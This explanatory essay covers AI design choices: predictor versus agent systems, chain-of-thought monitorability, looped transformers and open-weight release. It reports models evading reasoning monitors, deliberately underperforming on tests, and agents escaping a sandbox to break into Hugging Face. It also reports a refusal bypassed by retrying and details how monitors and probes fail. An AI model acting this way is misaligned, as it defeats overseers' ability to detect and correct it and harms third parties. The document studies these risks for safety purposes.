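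Most of Scientist AI has still only been designed, not built. The 2026 paper describes what rewriting the data has to achieve but doesn't provide a finished algorithm. By late November 2026, LawZero had published design papers and an experiment on existing language models, but apparently no trained Scientist AI. In July, the chipmaker NVIDIA donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) described as essential for training and evaluating the core components at scale.

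Other researchers have tested the narrower idea of checking agents with predictions. *SafePred* (2026) introduces a small model, trained on about 1,500 predictions by larger models, that forecasts the risks of what a computer-using agent is about to do. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (November 2026) found that giving predictions more influence over an agent didn't steadily make it safer. The benefit varied with the model and the environment. The checks also made agents substantially more expensive to run and could reduce the number of tasks they completed.

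Neither system uses LawZero's training method, so these results don't show whether a predictor trained that way would be more reliable. But they suggest that a developer can add a check and gain little safety from it. *AI Safety* (2026) proposes combining Scientist AI with independent verification and operational controls, so that a wrong forecast alone wouldn't let a harmful action through.

### Why developers build agents

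Gwern argues that agents will beat tools because customers want results more than advice, and a person who has to approve every step slows the work down. If people account for a share h of the time a process takes, even an infinitely fast AI can speed it up by a factor of at most 1/h. For example, if human review takes half the time, AI can at most double the speed.

The pressure to remove human reviewers grows as AI gets cheaper. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, if a company now spends as much on human review as on AI, review would make up about 94% of the combined cost after two years. The researchers add that tasks that still need people could become bottlenecks, increasing the pressure to automate them.

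Human review doesn't always improve results. Gwern describes chess tournaments in which people teamed up with programs. At first the people contributed a lot, but from about 2007 teams increasingly won because the human on the opposing team had made a mistake.

Gwern's more original claim is that agents also learn better. A system that chooses what to study can skip examples that would teach it little. On one simple problem, this cuts the number of examples needed to reach an error rate of ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). For an error rate of 0.1%, that means roughly 7 examples instead of 1,000, ignoring constants. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict human moves, but it became superhuman only after it had played against itself and learned which moves won. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose to only answer questions, so with enough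 training the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

But this last argument doesn't show that developers know how to train an agent to hold back when it should. Many of Gwern's examples also involve modest actions. A program that picks its next training example doesn't need a bank account or a plan for the coming year. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that a predictor could suggest informative experiments without being an agent, and people could then decide which ones to run.

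The harder question is how much capability a developer loses by giving up rewards for real-world results. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, and consequence invariance rules out some forms of it. The loss might be smaller in mathematics and programming than in other fields, because proofs and program outputs can be added to the training data as facts, whereas a long business negotiation produces nothing as easy to verify.

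*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, doubts that developers can make an AI a tool simply by deciding to. Models tend to behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective, and some have already found ways around the limits of their tests. If this is right, a model could still have goals even if the product built on it had no means to act.

### Tools by law, or safer agents

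The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues for tools in Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future*. He defines a tool more broadly than Karnofsky does and allows it some autonomy. He wants to prevent systems that are highly autonomous, general and highly capable all at once. He would accept an autonomous program that only bids in auctions, or a system that is superhuman at one scientific task and controlled by people. He thinks people should make the important decisions and any autonomous part should come with a guarantee.

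Aguirre defines a guarantee as a numerical probability of failure and a good reason to believe it. In some cases the reason could be a mathematical proof, for instance that a person can always shut a program down. Such proofs are currently possible for short programs and simple properties. Aguirre hopes that AI will help people prove much more, but he calls the plan very ambitious. His proposal therefore depends on guarantees that nobody can yet give for a large neural network.

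Aguirre thinks that humanity "may lose surprisingly little" by keeping to tools, because narrow systems are already superhuman at some tasks and scientists could use them to work much faster. He admits that some cures would take longer and considers this a real loss. But he argues that people could still build more powerful systems later, once they knew how to do it safely, whereas a catastrophe might be permanent. His argument is about what society should choose, so it doesn't address Gwern's point that a company offering only tools would lose customers. Aguirre instead envisions limits on computing power that would stop anyone from building superintelligence, so tools wouldn't have to compete with it.

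Bengio himself has moved towards agents. He told 80,000 Hours that he had put too much emphasis on predictors without goals, when "the world is demanding" agents. He wants to build a guardrail first, and then use the predictor to choose actions. A program would use it to estimate how likely each action was to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and would choose on that basis.

This deals with the commercial objection, but a search for actions that score well can also find the predictor's mistakes. If a guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000 and its errors are independent, an agent that submits 1,000 harmful plans has about a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. Part of Bengio's response is to have the predictor also estimate how reliable its answers are, and to have the system reject questions it can't answer reliably. The 2026 proof doesn't cover such agents,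 which LawZero says it is now researching.

### The competitive cost

Nobody has measured how far a developer would fall behind if it gave up agents. Bengio says his design, Scientist AI, could use the same raw data and most of the same methods as current models. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, Bengio believes it need not cost more and might be more capable. Critics reply that the leading models improve so fast, and are so expensive to match, that Scientist AI could arrive too late to matter.

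Bengio's estimate is a forecast by the system's designer, and no one has yet trained a large version to test it. It may also be optimistic, because developers would have to rewrite an enormous amount of data and the system would sometimes have to consider several explanations before it answered. Gwern expects agents to have a large and growing advantage, but much of his evidence comes from the smaller neural networks of the 2010s. The November study of guardrails is more recent and found a real drawback, but it tested checks on agents and didn't measure how much a company's research would slow down if people had to approve every step.

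As a rough calculation, suppose a developer works at a fraction r of its rival's speed because it uses only tools. If it starts L months ahead, measured at the rival's pace, it keeps its lead for L/(1 − r) months. A three-month lead would last six months at half the rival's speed and 15 months at 80%. Leads among the top American companies are short enough that even a modest slowdown could decide who finishes first.

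A developer could reduce this loss by selling agents to customers while keeping them out of its own AI research, where a hidden flaw in an agent could pass to the next model. Unfortunately, a small gain in speed could also be worth the most there.

Even if non-agentic systems carried no competitive disadvantage, developers would still have reasons to race. Bostrom warns that an oracle could give its operator a decisive strategic advantage, and the operator could also ask it how to build an agent. In the 2013 model's terms, a good non-agentic design would lower the safety tax but might not reduce enmity. An agreement not to build agents could remove the competitive disadvantage, since no company would lose business to a rival that built them. But inspectors would have to check how developers used their models as well as which models they had, because the same weights can run an oracle or an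 agent.

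## Reasoning that people can read or hidden computation

After choosing between an oracle and an agent, a developer still has to decide how the system will reason. Today's leading models do most of their long reasoning in a chain of thought, which people and monitoring programs can read for signs of trouble. Other designs do more of it inside the network, as long lists of numbers that nobody can easily interpret. The choice affects monitorability, which is how well people or tools can tell what a model is doing, including whether it will cause harm. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls monitorability a core pillar of the company's safety cases, its arguments that a model is safe enough to train or use.

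### One sum in three designs

Calculating (7 × 8 − 6) × 3 + 4 takes four steps, and each step after the first needs the previous result. The results are 56, 50, 150 and 154.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. To choose the next token, a transformer turns the text so far into lists of numbers and passes them through the layers, each of which modifies them. The model picks the token from the last layer's output. Because the number of layers is fixed, the model can do only a limited number of steps that each build on the previous one before it has to write a token.

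A six-layer transformer that needs three layers for each step of arithmetic can do only two steps per pass. Given a four-step problem, it might work out 56 and then 50 on its first pass, and write "50". On its second pass it would read the "50", work out 150 and then 154, and write "154". If it had to answer immediately, it would get only as far as 50 and have to guess. Because it wrote the 50 down, a reader can check the first half of the work.

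A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it writes, a technique also called recurrent depth. The first loop produces 50 as internal numbers, which go back to the first layer. The second loop turns them into 154, and the model writes only the answer. A latent-reasoning model can also move to the next position in the text without choosing a word, carrying its internal numbers forward. It could work through a much longer problem this way and still write only the result.

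In general, if a problem needs D layers of dependent work, and a model has L layers and runs them R times per token, the model must write at least

D/(R × L)

tokens, rounded up. With D = 600 and L = 60, a standard transformer (R = 1) needs ten tokens, and one that loops four times needs three. Real networks don't divide their work this neatly, but the formula shows why more loops can mean less text.

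Looping is attractive because a model can do more steps with the same weights and doesn't have to reduce each intermediate result to one token. A token from a vocabulary of 200,000 carries at most about 18 bits of information, while the model's internal numbers can carry many thousands. Looping doesn't automatically save computation, since both designs in the example use 12 layers of work.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak et al.) recalls that ten years earlier, researchers expected agents to reason entirely in numbers that people can't read, so that people could supervise only their behaviour. The paper considers it lucky that this didn't happen. Developers chose the design that produces a written chain of thought for reasons unrelated to supervision, and they could replace it for unrelated reasons too.

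### How much the text reveals

In 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and other organizations described readable reasoning as a fragile opportunity for AI safety (Korbak, Balesni et al., *Chain of Thought Monitorability*). They acknowledged that monitoring this reasoning misses some misbehaviour, but asked developers to consider how their design decisions would affect the ability to monitor it.

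*Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study, found that monitors reading the chain of thought caught more than monitors that saw only a model's actions. Longer chains of thought were typically easier to monitor. Most of the leading models it tested were fairly but not perfectly monitorable.

A chain of thought can still leave out something that influenced the model's answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a test from April 2025 in which Anthropic gave models hints about the answers to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. But Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava later showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations judged unfaithful for not mentioning the hint counted as faithful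 by other measures.

A model can use a hint without writing out any reasoning, so tests with hints were hard cases for a monitor. Written reasoning is more reliable when a task is too long for the model to do without it, and becomes less reliable as models can do longer tasks without writing anything out.

### OpenAI's study of November 2026

The OpenAI study published on 10 November examines what raises the limit and what helps models control the text they do write. It uses two proxies for monitorability. The first is how well a model solves problems without a chain of thought, when it has to answer directly. The second is controllability, or how well a model can change its chain of thought on request. In a typical controllability test, a model has to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. A model that scores high on the first measure needs less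 written reasoning, and one that scores high on the second might be able to keep revealing information out of its chain of thought.

According to Inc. Russia, the study covers OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. It looks at four influences:

| Influence | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | Lower log-perplexity improves reasoning without chain of thought |
| Architecture | Some changes also improve it |
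| Reinforcement learning | Can increase controllability |
| Model-generated data | Can increase controllability |

OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers build more intelligent ones.

The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a March 2026 study of more than 13 leading models by researchers from OpenAI and three universities. The study measured controllability by testing whether models followed instructions about their chains of thought. They did so between 0.1% and 36.1% of the time, and most scored below 10%. They followed instructions about their final answers 38% to 69% of the time. GPT-5.2, told not to write "XOR", noticed that it had done so and then wrote it four more times. At the time, OpenAI thought controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring.

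Six months later, in reasoning chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such instructions 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*.

The March study also found that reinforcement learning reduced controllability, by more than a factor of ten in the training runs it followed. The November study found that it can increase controllability. Both could be right, since "reinforcement learning" covers many kinds of tasks and graders, and a grader that rewards following instructions closely might teach a model to follow them in its reasoning too. But because the results differ, developers can't assume that more reinforcement learning will keep reasoning readable.

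Neither proxy measures hidden misbehaviour directly, and OpenAI calls both imperfect. Avoiding a word is much easier than concealing a plan. Inc. Russia reports that in some tests, models with more control over their chains of thought were no better at getting past monitors. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning. The proxies are therefore better evidence that a safeguard is weakening than of how much a monitor will miss.

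### Why better prediction leads to less writing

Pretraining rewards a model for doing calculations without writing out the steps. Suppose the training text contains "(7 × 8 − 6) × 3 + 4 = 154". The model has to assign a probability to 154 before it can write any working, so the surest way to score well is to do the calculation internally. Log-perplexity is the average loss per token, and the loss on this token is about 4.6 if the model gives the right number a probability of 1%, but only about 0.1 if it gives it 90%. Much of the improvement in log-perplexity comes from knowing more words and facts, but some has to come from internal calculations like this one.

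draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers evidence that the models with lower log-perplexity after pretraining are also better, once fully trained, at working without a chain of thought. The correlation is strong, but newer models differ in many ways at once, including size, data and later training, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from better prediction alone. The history of OpenAI's models fits the pattern roughly. Mowshowitz points out that the company's log-perplexity hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and then fell quickly through to GPT-6.2. The jump in controllability came during that second period.

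If better pretraining causes a model's reasoning to become less readable, a developer that refuses to use looped models will still lose some readability each time it improves pretraining. A ban on looped models would then slow the loss but not stop it.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has confirmed that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors in sabotage tasks. In most of these tests, people had asked for the behaviour. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

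OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. In one test in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the model had to solve unrelated mathematical problems that required written working, and a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions always noticed. OpenAI infers that the danger may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. But *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that written notes can help with a harmful task even if nothing in them looks harmful. If so, the danger extends to longer tasks than OpenAI suggests.

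AISI also found that, without a chain of thought, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take people about 30 minutes. *Astra is hard to monitor* puts the time expected from the model's general ability at 5 to 9 minutes. AISI had little time for the work and warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the 30-minute figure. It also could not finish testing how well Astra could be monitored when acting as an agent.

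The evidence about Astra's architecture is less direct. The technology publication The Information reported that Astra is a looped transformer, and in December draganover still described this as "reportedly" true. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, treated it as a rumour a few days after the model's release. *Astra is hard to monitor* says that OpenAI uses only a small amount of recurrent depth, and expresses the belief that this has done minimal damage so far. Korbak, then at OpenAI, attributed the fall in monitorability to greater intelligence rather than "architecture changes". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* says that phrase almost certainly refers to recurrent depth. There is therefore reasonable evidence that Astra uses some looping, but no independent evidence of how much it matters.

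Korbak also denied that OpenAI had directly trained Astra's chain of thought to look good. Such training is risky because a model punished for incriminating thoughts may learn to stop writing them while behaving just as badly. Developers have done this by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses training runs in which OpenAI's graders could see the chains of thought of earlier models, and says that Anthropic had made the same error. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, which presented evidence that this hadn't damaged monitorability. *Astra is hard to monitor* suggests that another possible cause is newer training data, which may contain many descriptions of how companies monitor their models.

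Developers could reverse the fall if it was caused by a few loops, a faulty grader or a batch of data. If the cause is intelligence itself, every developer will face the same problem as its models improve. The trend has continued since September. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports, citing the model's system card, that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

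### The pressure on other developers

Readable reasoning can be expensive to run. Inc. Russia describes earlier OpenAI research in which a fairly small model with a long chain of thought could sometimes match a stronger model that wrote less. The small model was easier to monitor but needed more computing power. A company that answers millions of requests would pay for that extra computing power each time, and its customers would wait longer.

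Suppose a developer needs twice as much computing power to get the same results when it keeps its model's reasoning readable. At the tenfold yearly growth in effective compute that Genewein and colleagues estimate, this would set the developer back roughly 3.6 months. If it needs only 30% more computing power, the delay is about six weeks. Among the leading American companies, the longer delay could erase a company's entire lead, and the shorter one a good part of it. Nobody has published a reliable figure for how much extra computing power readable reasoning requires, and the amount probably depends on the task.

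If one company switches to a cheaper or stronger hidden design, its rivals must either switch too or accept a disadvantage, even if all of them would prefer everyone's reasoning to stay readable. But a company also benefits from keeping its own models' reasoning readable. OpenAI relies on chains of thought to find faults during training, and it used them to investigate how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Without readable reasoning, its models would be harder to correct. This reason for restraint weakens if monitoring is going to fail anyway. In a passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, Pachocki wrote in September that OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring was "progressively diminishing", and a rival that believes him has less to lose by switching.

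False beliefs could have the same effect. When reports of Astra's architecture appeared, some people concluded that it had already abandoned readable reasoning, and Pachocki hurried to correct them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, says Pachocki wanted to avoid starting a race to the bottom. Outsiders have few ways to check such claims. They can't inspect the network. OpenAI also doesn't offer the public a version of Astra that answers without writing out its reasoning, so outsiders can't measure how well it performs that way.

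### Agreements and published measurements

Developers could agree to keep their models' reasoning readable. OpenAI's system card says the company "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit", but Gizmodo notes that the card doesn't explain how OpenAI might define that limit. Without a number, neither OpenAI's staff nor its rivals can tell when the company has reached the limit. An agreement that banned particular designs would be easier to write, but it would miss losses in readability that come from better pretraining, and developers could find designs that hide reasoning but aren't covered by the wording.

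Pachocki proposes common limits on pretraining, based partly on log-perplexity. One milestone that could lift these limits is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). The limits wouldn't necessarily catch a change in reinforcement learning that gave a model more control over its chain of thought.

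Any agreement needs measurements that companies can compare. draganover wants every leading developer to publish how its models' log-perplexity relates to the length of task they can do without a chain of thought, as OpenAI has done. OpenAI has also released test data and code so that other companies can report monitorability, and has added results for several older models to their system cards. Microsoft has shown that the log-perplexity part of draganover's request is practical by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's own data and reporting a log-perplexity of 0.819. The two companies' models tokenize text the same way, so their figures are directly comparable, but most other developers' figures would need conversion.

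Publication also has weaknesses. Some of OpenAI's tests use private or restricted data, so others can't repeat all of them. Public test problems can end up in training data, as AISI feared with Astra. A developer that reports a sharp rise in silent reasoning also shows its rivals that it has found something worth copying.

### Training for readability, or monitoring something else

Developers might also be able to train models to be more readable. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a chain of thought for how much it reveals about the model's output. The quantity is called mutual information:

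I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output Y, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains after reading the chain of thought C. Suppose a model answers yes or no equally often, which is one bit of uncertainty. If its chain of thought lets a reader predict the answer with 90% accuracy, about 0.47 bits remain, so the text provides 0.53.

Bakker and Anwar tested this on three models whose chains of thought had become less monitorable in different ways, and monitorability improved in all three. The method doesn't train the model against a monitor, so it avoids one incentive to deceive. But mutual information alone can't be used to tell whether a chain of thought explains the answer or just states it early. A chain of thought that contained only the word "yes" would make the answer perfectly predictable without giving any reason for it. The method would also need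 testing on models as capable as Astra, which can do much more without writing out their reasoning.

If a model's written reasoning reveals too little to rely on, developers can monitor the network's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it runs. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a system in which small programs called probes look for suspicious patterns in the activations, while other models review the reasoning and tool use. Investigative agents can then read the full record and decide whether to alert a person.

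OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident through this system. It raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped their isolated test environment, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew about the incident when it strengthened its monitoring. A probe trained on known kinds of misbehaviour may miss a new kind. Developers would probably also have to retest their probes for a looped or latent design, because more of the reasoning would happen in the numbers the probes interpret.

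Actions are harder to hide than thoughts, and monitors that check only actions caught more of Astra's misbehaviour than of earlier models'. These monitors are most useful when harm takes several visible steps, but much less useful when a model deliberately does badly on a safety test, because its actions may look like ordinary failure. OpenAI acknowledged that it probably could not reliably catch Astra doing this covertly.

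Giving a monitor more information doesn't always help. In a simulation by AISI, GPT-6.2 Astra served as a monitor and missed 19% of the records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. When AISI also gave it the full chains of thought, it missed 51%. Exame notes that OpenAI's system card gives neither the number of records nor a reason for the worse result. The written reasoning may have made bad actions seem justified. AISI also warns that models from the same family may share blind spots, and OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI's models to process full chains of thought.

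A developer could avoid that loss by running a separate action-only monitor as well and investigating whatever either monitor flagged. In AISI's test, the pair would have missed at most 19%. Running both would produce more false alarms and use more computing power, which would add to the safety tax that makes hidden reasoning tempting.

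## Which research to publish

A developer that publishes a better way to monitor its models may make rival systems safer, but publishing a better way to train them lets rivals catch up. Many results do some of both, so developers have to decide case by case. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) analyzes the main kinds of information that a project could share. The table follows his analysis for the final stages of a race.

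| Published | Who gains most | Leader's lead | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific ideas | Rivals with the computing power to use them | Shrinks | Less room to pause, but more outsiders can look for problems |
| Source code | The same rivals, with less effort | Shrinks faster | As for ideas, but projects may also copy each other's flaws |
| Data | Makers of similar products | Usually changes little | Usually changes little; privacy may suffer |
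| Safety techniques | Everyone | Changes little, unless they also improve capability | Improves |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Governments, the public and rivals | No direct change | Mixed: better preparation, perhaps harder racing |
| Goals and governance | Projects whose goals many people share | Changes little | Improves if rivals come to trust each other |

Publishing ideas and code affects the race between developers most. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, so the leader has less time to spare. Bostrom imagines a safety mechanism that takes six months to build and that nobody can start on until the rest of the system works. A leader that is only two months ahead would have to give up first place to build it.

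Who benefits from shared ideas depends on what is scarce. In a simple model that Bostrom gives in a note, an AI requires k key ideas, and each researcher finds any one of them at a rate r per year. A team of n people that works for y years finds them all with probability

(1 − exp(−rny))ᵏ.

If ry is 0.1 and three ideas are missing, a team of ten is about 290 times as likely to succeed as one person working alone. If two of those ideas are public, the team is less than seven times as likely. Openness therefore helps small groups when success depends on finding missing ideas. When success depends on computing power instead, openness helps whoever can afford the most of it. The situation in 2026 is closer to this second case.

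Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, argues that papers and data are safer to share than code, because it is hard to rebuild a working system from a description. AI systems that write research code have probably made rebuilding easier since then. She also suggests publishing the code that defines what a system is trying to achieve, but not the code that makes it good at achieving it. Outsiders would learn less from this about a current language model, because its behaviour also depends on its training data and on how graders scored its attempts.

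Bostrom says little about data, except that a data set is often useful for one application and not for research in general. This is truer of medical scans than of the worked solutions and programs that companies now use to train general models, because such data can improve a rival's model at many tasks.

Openness about capabilities would let governments and the public prepare, and would show a government when to take over a project. Openness about goals could make rivals less afraid of losing, particularly if companies back it up by owning shares in each other or by letting a neutral party monitor them. Rivals have little reason to believe a statement of good intentions alone, because an insincere company could make it just as easily.

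These effects fit the extended formula from the 2013 model, s = min(1, Δ/(te)), where s is the leader's safety, Δ is its lead, t is the capability given up for each unit of safety, and e is enmity. Publishing ideas and code lowers Δ, publishing safety techniques lowers t, and openness about goals may lower e. Bostrom adds that a developer could also lower enmity by committing to share its results, because its rivals would benefit even if they lost. By this formula, sharing ideas makes the leader more careful only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead.

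### Short-term gains and long-term risks

Bostrom separates short-term from long-term effects because the same publication can help now and do harm later. Once software exists, more people can use it at almost no extra cost, so publication quickly spreads the benefits. Over several years, publication might discourage investment, since a company earns less from an idea that others can use for free. But companies have other reasons to publish. Many of the best researchers want to work where they can build a public reputation, and the company that had the idea keeps a head start while others learn to use it. Bostrom's best guess is that a single developer speeds up progress by becoming more open, whereas a rule that made everyone more open could speed it up or slow it down.

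For the long term, he asks whether developers will be able to make advanced AI do what they intend, and whether the people who control it will use it for the common good. How much the leading project can slow down without being overtaken matters more here than a small change in the overall speed of progress. Results that a project publishes many years before superintelligence would have spread by the time its lead matters, even if it had kept them secret. A project could therefore publish early and stop later, but then nobody could treat its early openness as a promise to share the final system.

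The verdict can also depend on whose interests count. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year. If superintelligence would prevent most of those deaths, a one-year delay would mean that roughly 1% of the people now alive die before they can benefit. On simple assumptions, someone who cares only about people alive today should accept the delay if it lowers the risk of human extinction by about one percentage point. Someone who gives future generations equal weight should accept it for a much smaller reduction, because extinction would also prevent all later lives.

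People alive today may have another reason to favour openness, because a closer race makes it more likely that many people share the benefits. For any one person, getting some share matters far more than getting a large one. But people who focus on the present generation and people who focus on the long term may not disagree much about publication. Bostrom expects openness to have only a modest effect on speed, and a catastrophe would kill the present generation too. Even someone who thinks only of the long term can't be sure that delay is good, since superintelligence might prevent other disasters, such as an engineered pandemic.

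### One developer can decide for everyone

Developers often reach similar results within months of each other. If four of them keep a dangerous result secret, the fifth can still publish it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this is a problem even when everyone wants what is best for the world, because whoever is most optimistic about publishing makes the decision. If each of N developers wrongly judges the result safe with probability p, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is

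1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

With five developers and p = 0.1, this is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With ten it is about 65%.

Real developers read the same papers and hire from the same universities, so they would make many of the same mistakes. For a given p, this overlap lowers the chance that at least one of them publishes. They also have commercial reasons to publish or withhold research, which the model leaves out.

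Bostrom and colleagues recommend that anyone in this position be more reluctant to act than their own judgement suggests. In one of their examples, someone who is the only person able to publish should do so whenever they estimate the value to be above zero. If four people could publish, each should do so only if their estimate is at least 1, which is as large as the typical error. Voting also helps, since in the example with five developers a majority would wrongly approve publication less than 1% of the time. Even letting one developer, picked at random, decide for all five would cut the risk from 41% to 10%.

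Unfortunately, developers can't vote on a result without telling each other about it, and that alone may cause much of the harm of publishing it. Scientists in other fields have restrained themselves. In 1974, American microbiologists suspended research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until a conference the following year agreed on safety guidelines. The same arithmetic can also make restraint harder. If a pact to withhold something needs all five developers, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing, the pact has a 41% chance of failing.

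Deferring to the group can also silence people who are right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret US documents about the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than unsuccessful ones, and that a vote including outsiders might have supported Ellsberg. Who gets to vote matters a great deal when an employee wants to reveal a company's own failings, because most others who know about them may have something to lose.

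### Open weights

The curse is most serious when nobody can undo the decision. Once people have copied a model's weights, its developer can't get them back. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) explains that the developer can then no longer monitor how people use the model, ban users or withdraw it. Anyone with the weights can often easily reverse the training that taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Safeguards hardly hindered AISI's tests. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a hacking task, the testers got around the refusal by retrying a few times.

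The same access has benefits. Researchers can examine what happens inside the network, which they can't do with a model they reach only through a company's website. Some of AISI's safety research depends on this. Users can run an open model on their own computers without sending data to its developer, and they know it won't change. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that open weights let universities and small companies do AI research without depending on a few large companies.

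When Elon Musk helped to found OpenAI, he thought that if everyone had AI, no small group could use it to dominate the rest. Bostrom agrees that openness makes this kind of monopoly less likely, but doubts that having many AIs would keep people safe. AIs built from the same published code may all have the same flaw. Open weights also spread power less evenly than Musk hoped, because many people lack the computing power to run or adapt a large model.

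Misuse is already a practical concern. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3, an open model from Zhipu, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost about $1,000.

Defenders can use open models too. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026), Hugging Face used the earlier GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

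How much open weights speed up the race depends on who publishes them. If the leader published its best model, it would lose its lead over every rival able to run it. If a developer four months behind publishes its model, the leader stays four months ahead, but everyone further back can catch up to that developer. Having more close rivals usually raises the risk in the 2013 model of the race. CSET notes that adapting a finished model takes far less computing power than training one, so open weights also weaken American limits on chip exports to China.

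### How far open models lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates how long open models took to match scores that closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, had already reached. By this measure, the best open model on 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

Epoch AI found that open models lagged behind the best models by an average of four months between January and late May 2026, slightly longer than the three months between 2023 and October 2025. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. If it had required the open model to score strictly higher, the average would have been six months.

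The real gap may be larger. Epoch AI points out that open models tend to do worse on private tests and that companies don't release all their best models. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But it notes that researchers often run open models through other companies' servers, which may make the models look worse than they are.

In July 2026, AISI reported that open models were four to seven months behind closed models at hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. Open models were also cheaper. One long run of such an attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6,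 $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which didn't get as far as the other two.

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that gap for GLM-5.3. Barry's tests differ from AISI's, so the two results don't show that the gap grew after July. On either estimate, people who defend computer networks have only a few months to prepare before anyone can download a model as good at hacking as today's best public ones.

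### What developers publish and withhold

When OpenAI started in December 2015, its founders said they would encourage researchers to publish papers and code. A few weeks later, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote in an email that it would make sense to become less open as advanced AI got closer. He took the "open" in the name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI, even if OpenAI didn't share its science. OpenAI published the email in 2024, during a dispute with Musk. Sutskever's plan was the kind of reversible openness that, in Bostrom's view, can't reassure anyone about the final system.

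In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing articles. Because the company worried about misuse, it at first released only a small version. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model came out in November. By then, outsiders had published a copy of similar size, so withholding the weights had delayed public access to such a model by less than a year. OpenAI disclosed far less about GPT-4 in March 2023. Its technical report left out the model's size, architecture and training data, citing competition and safety.

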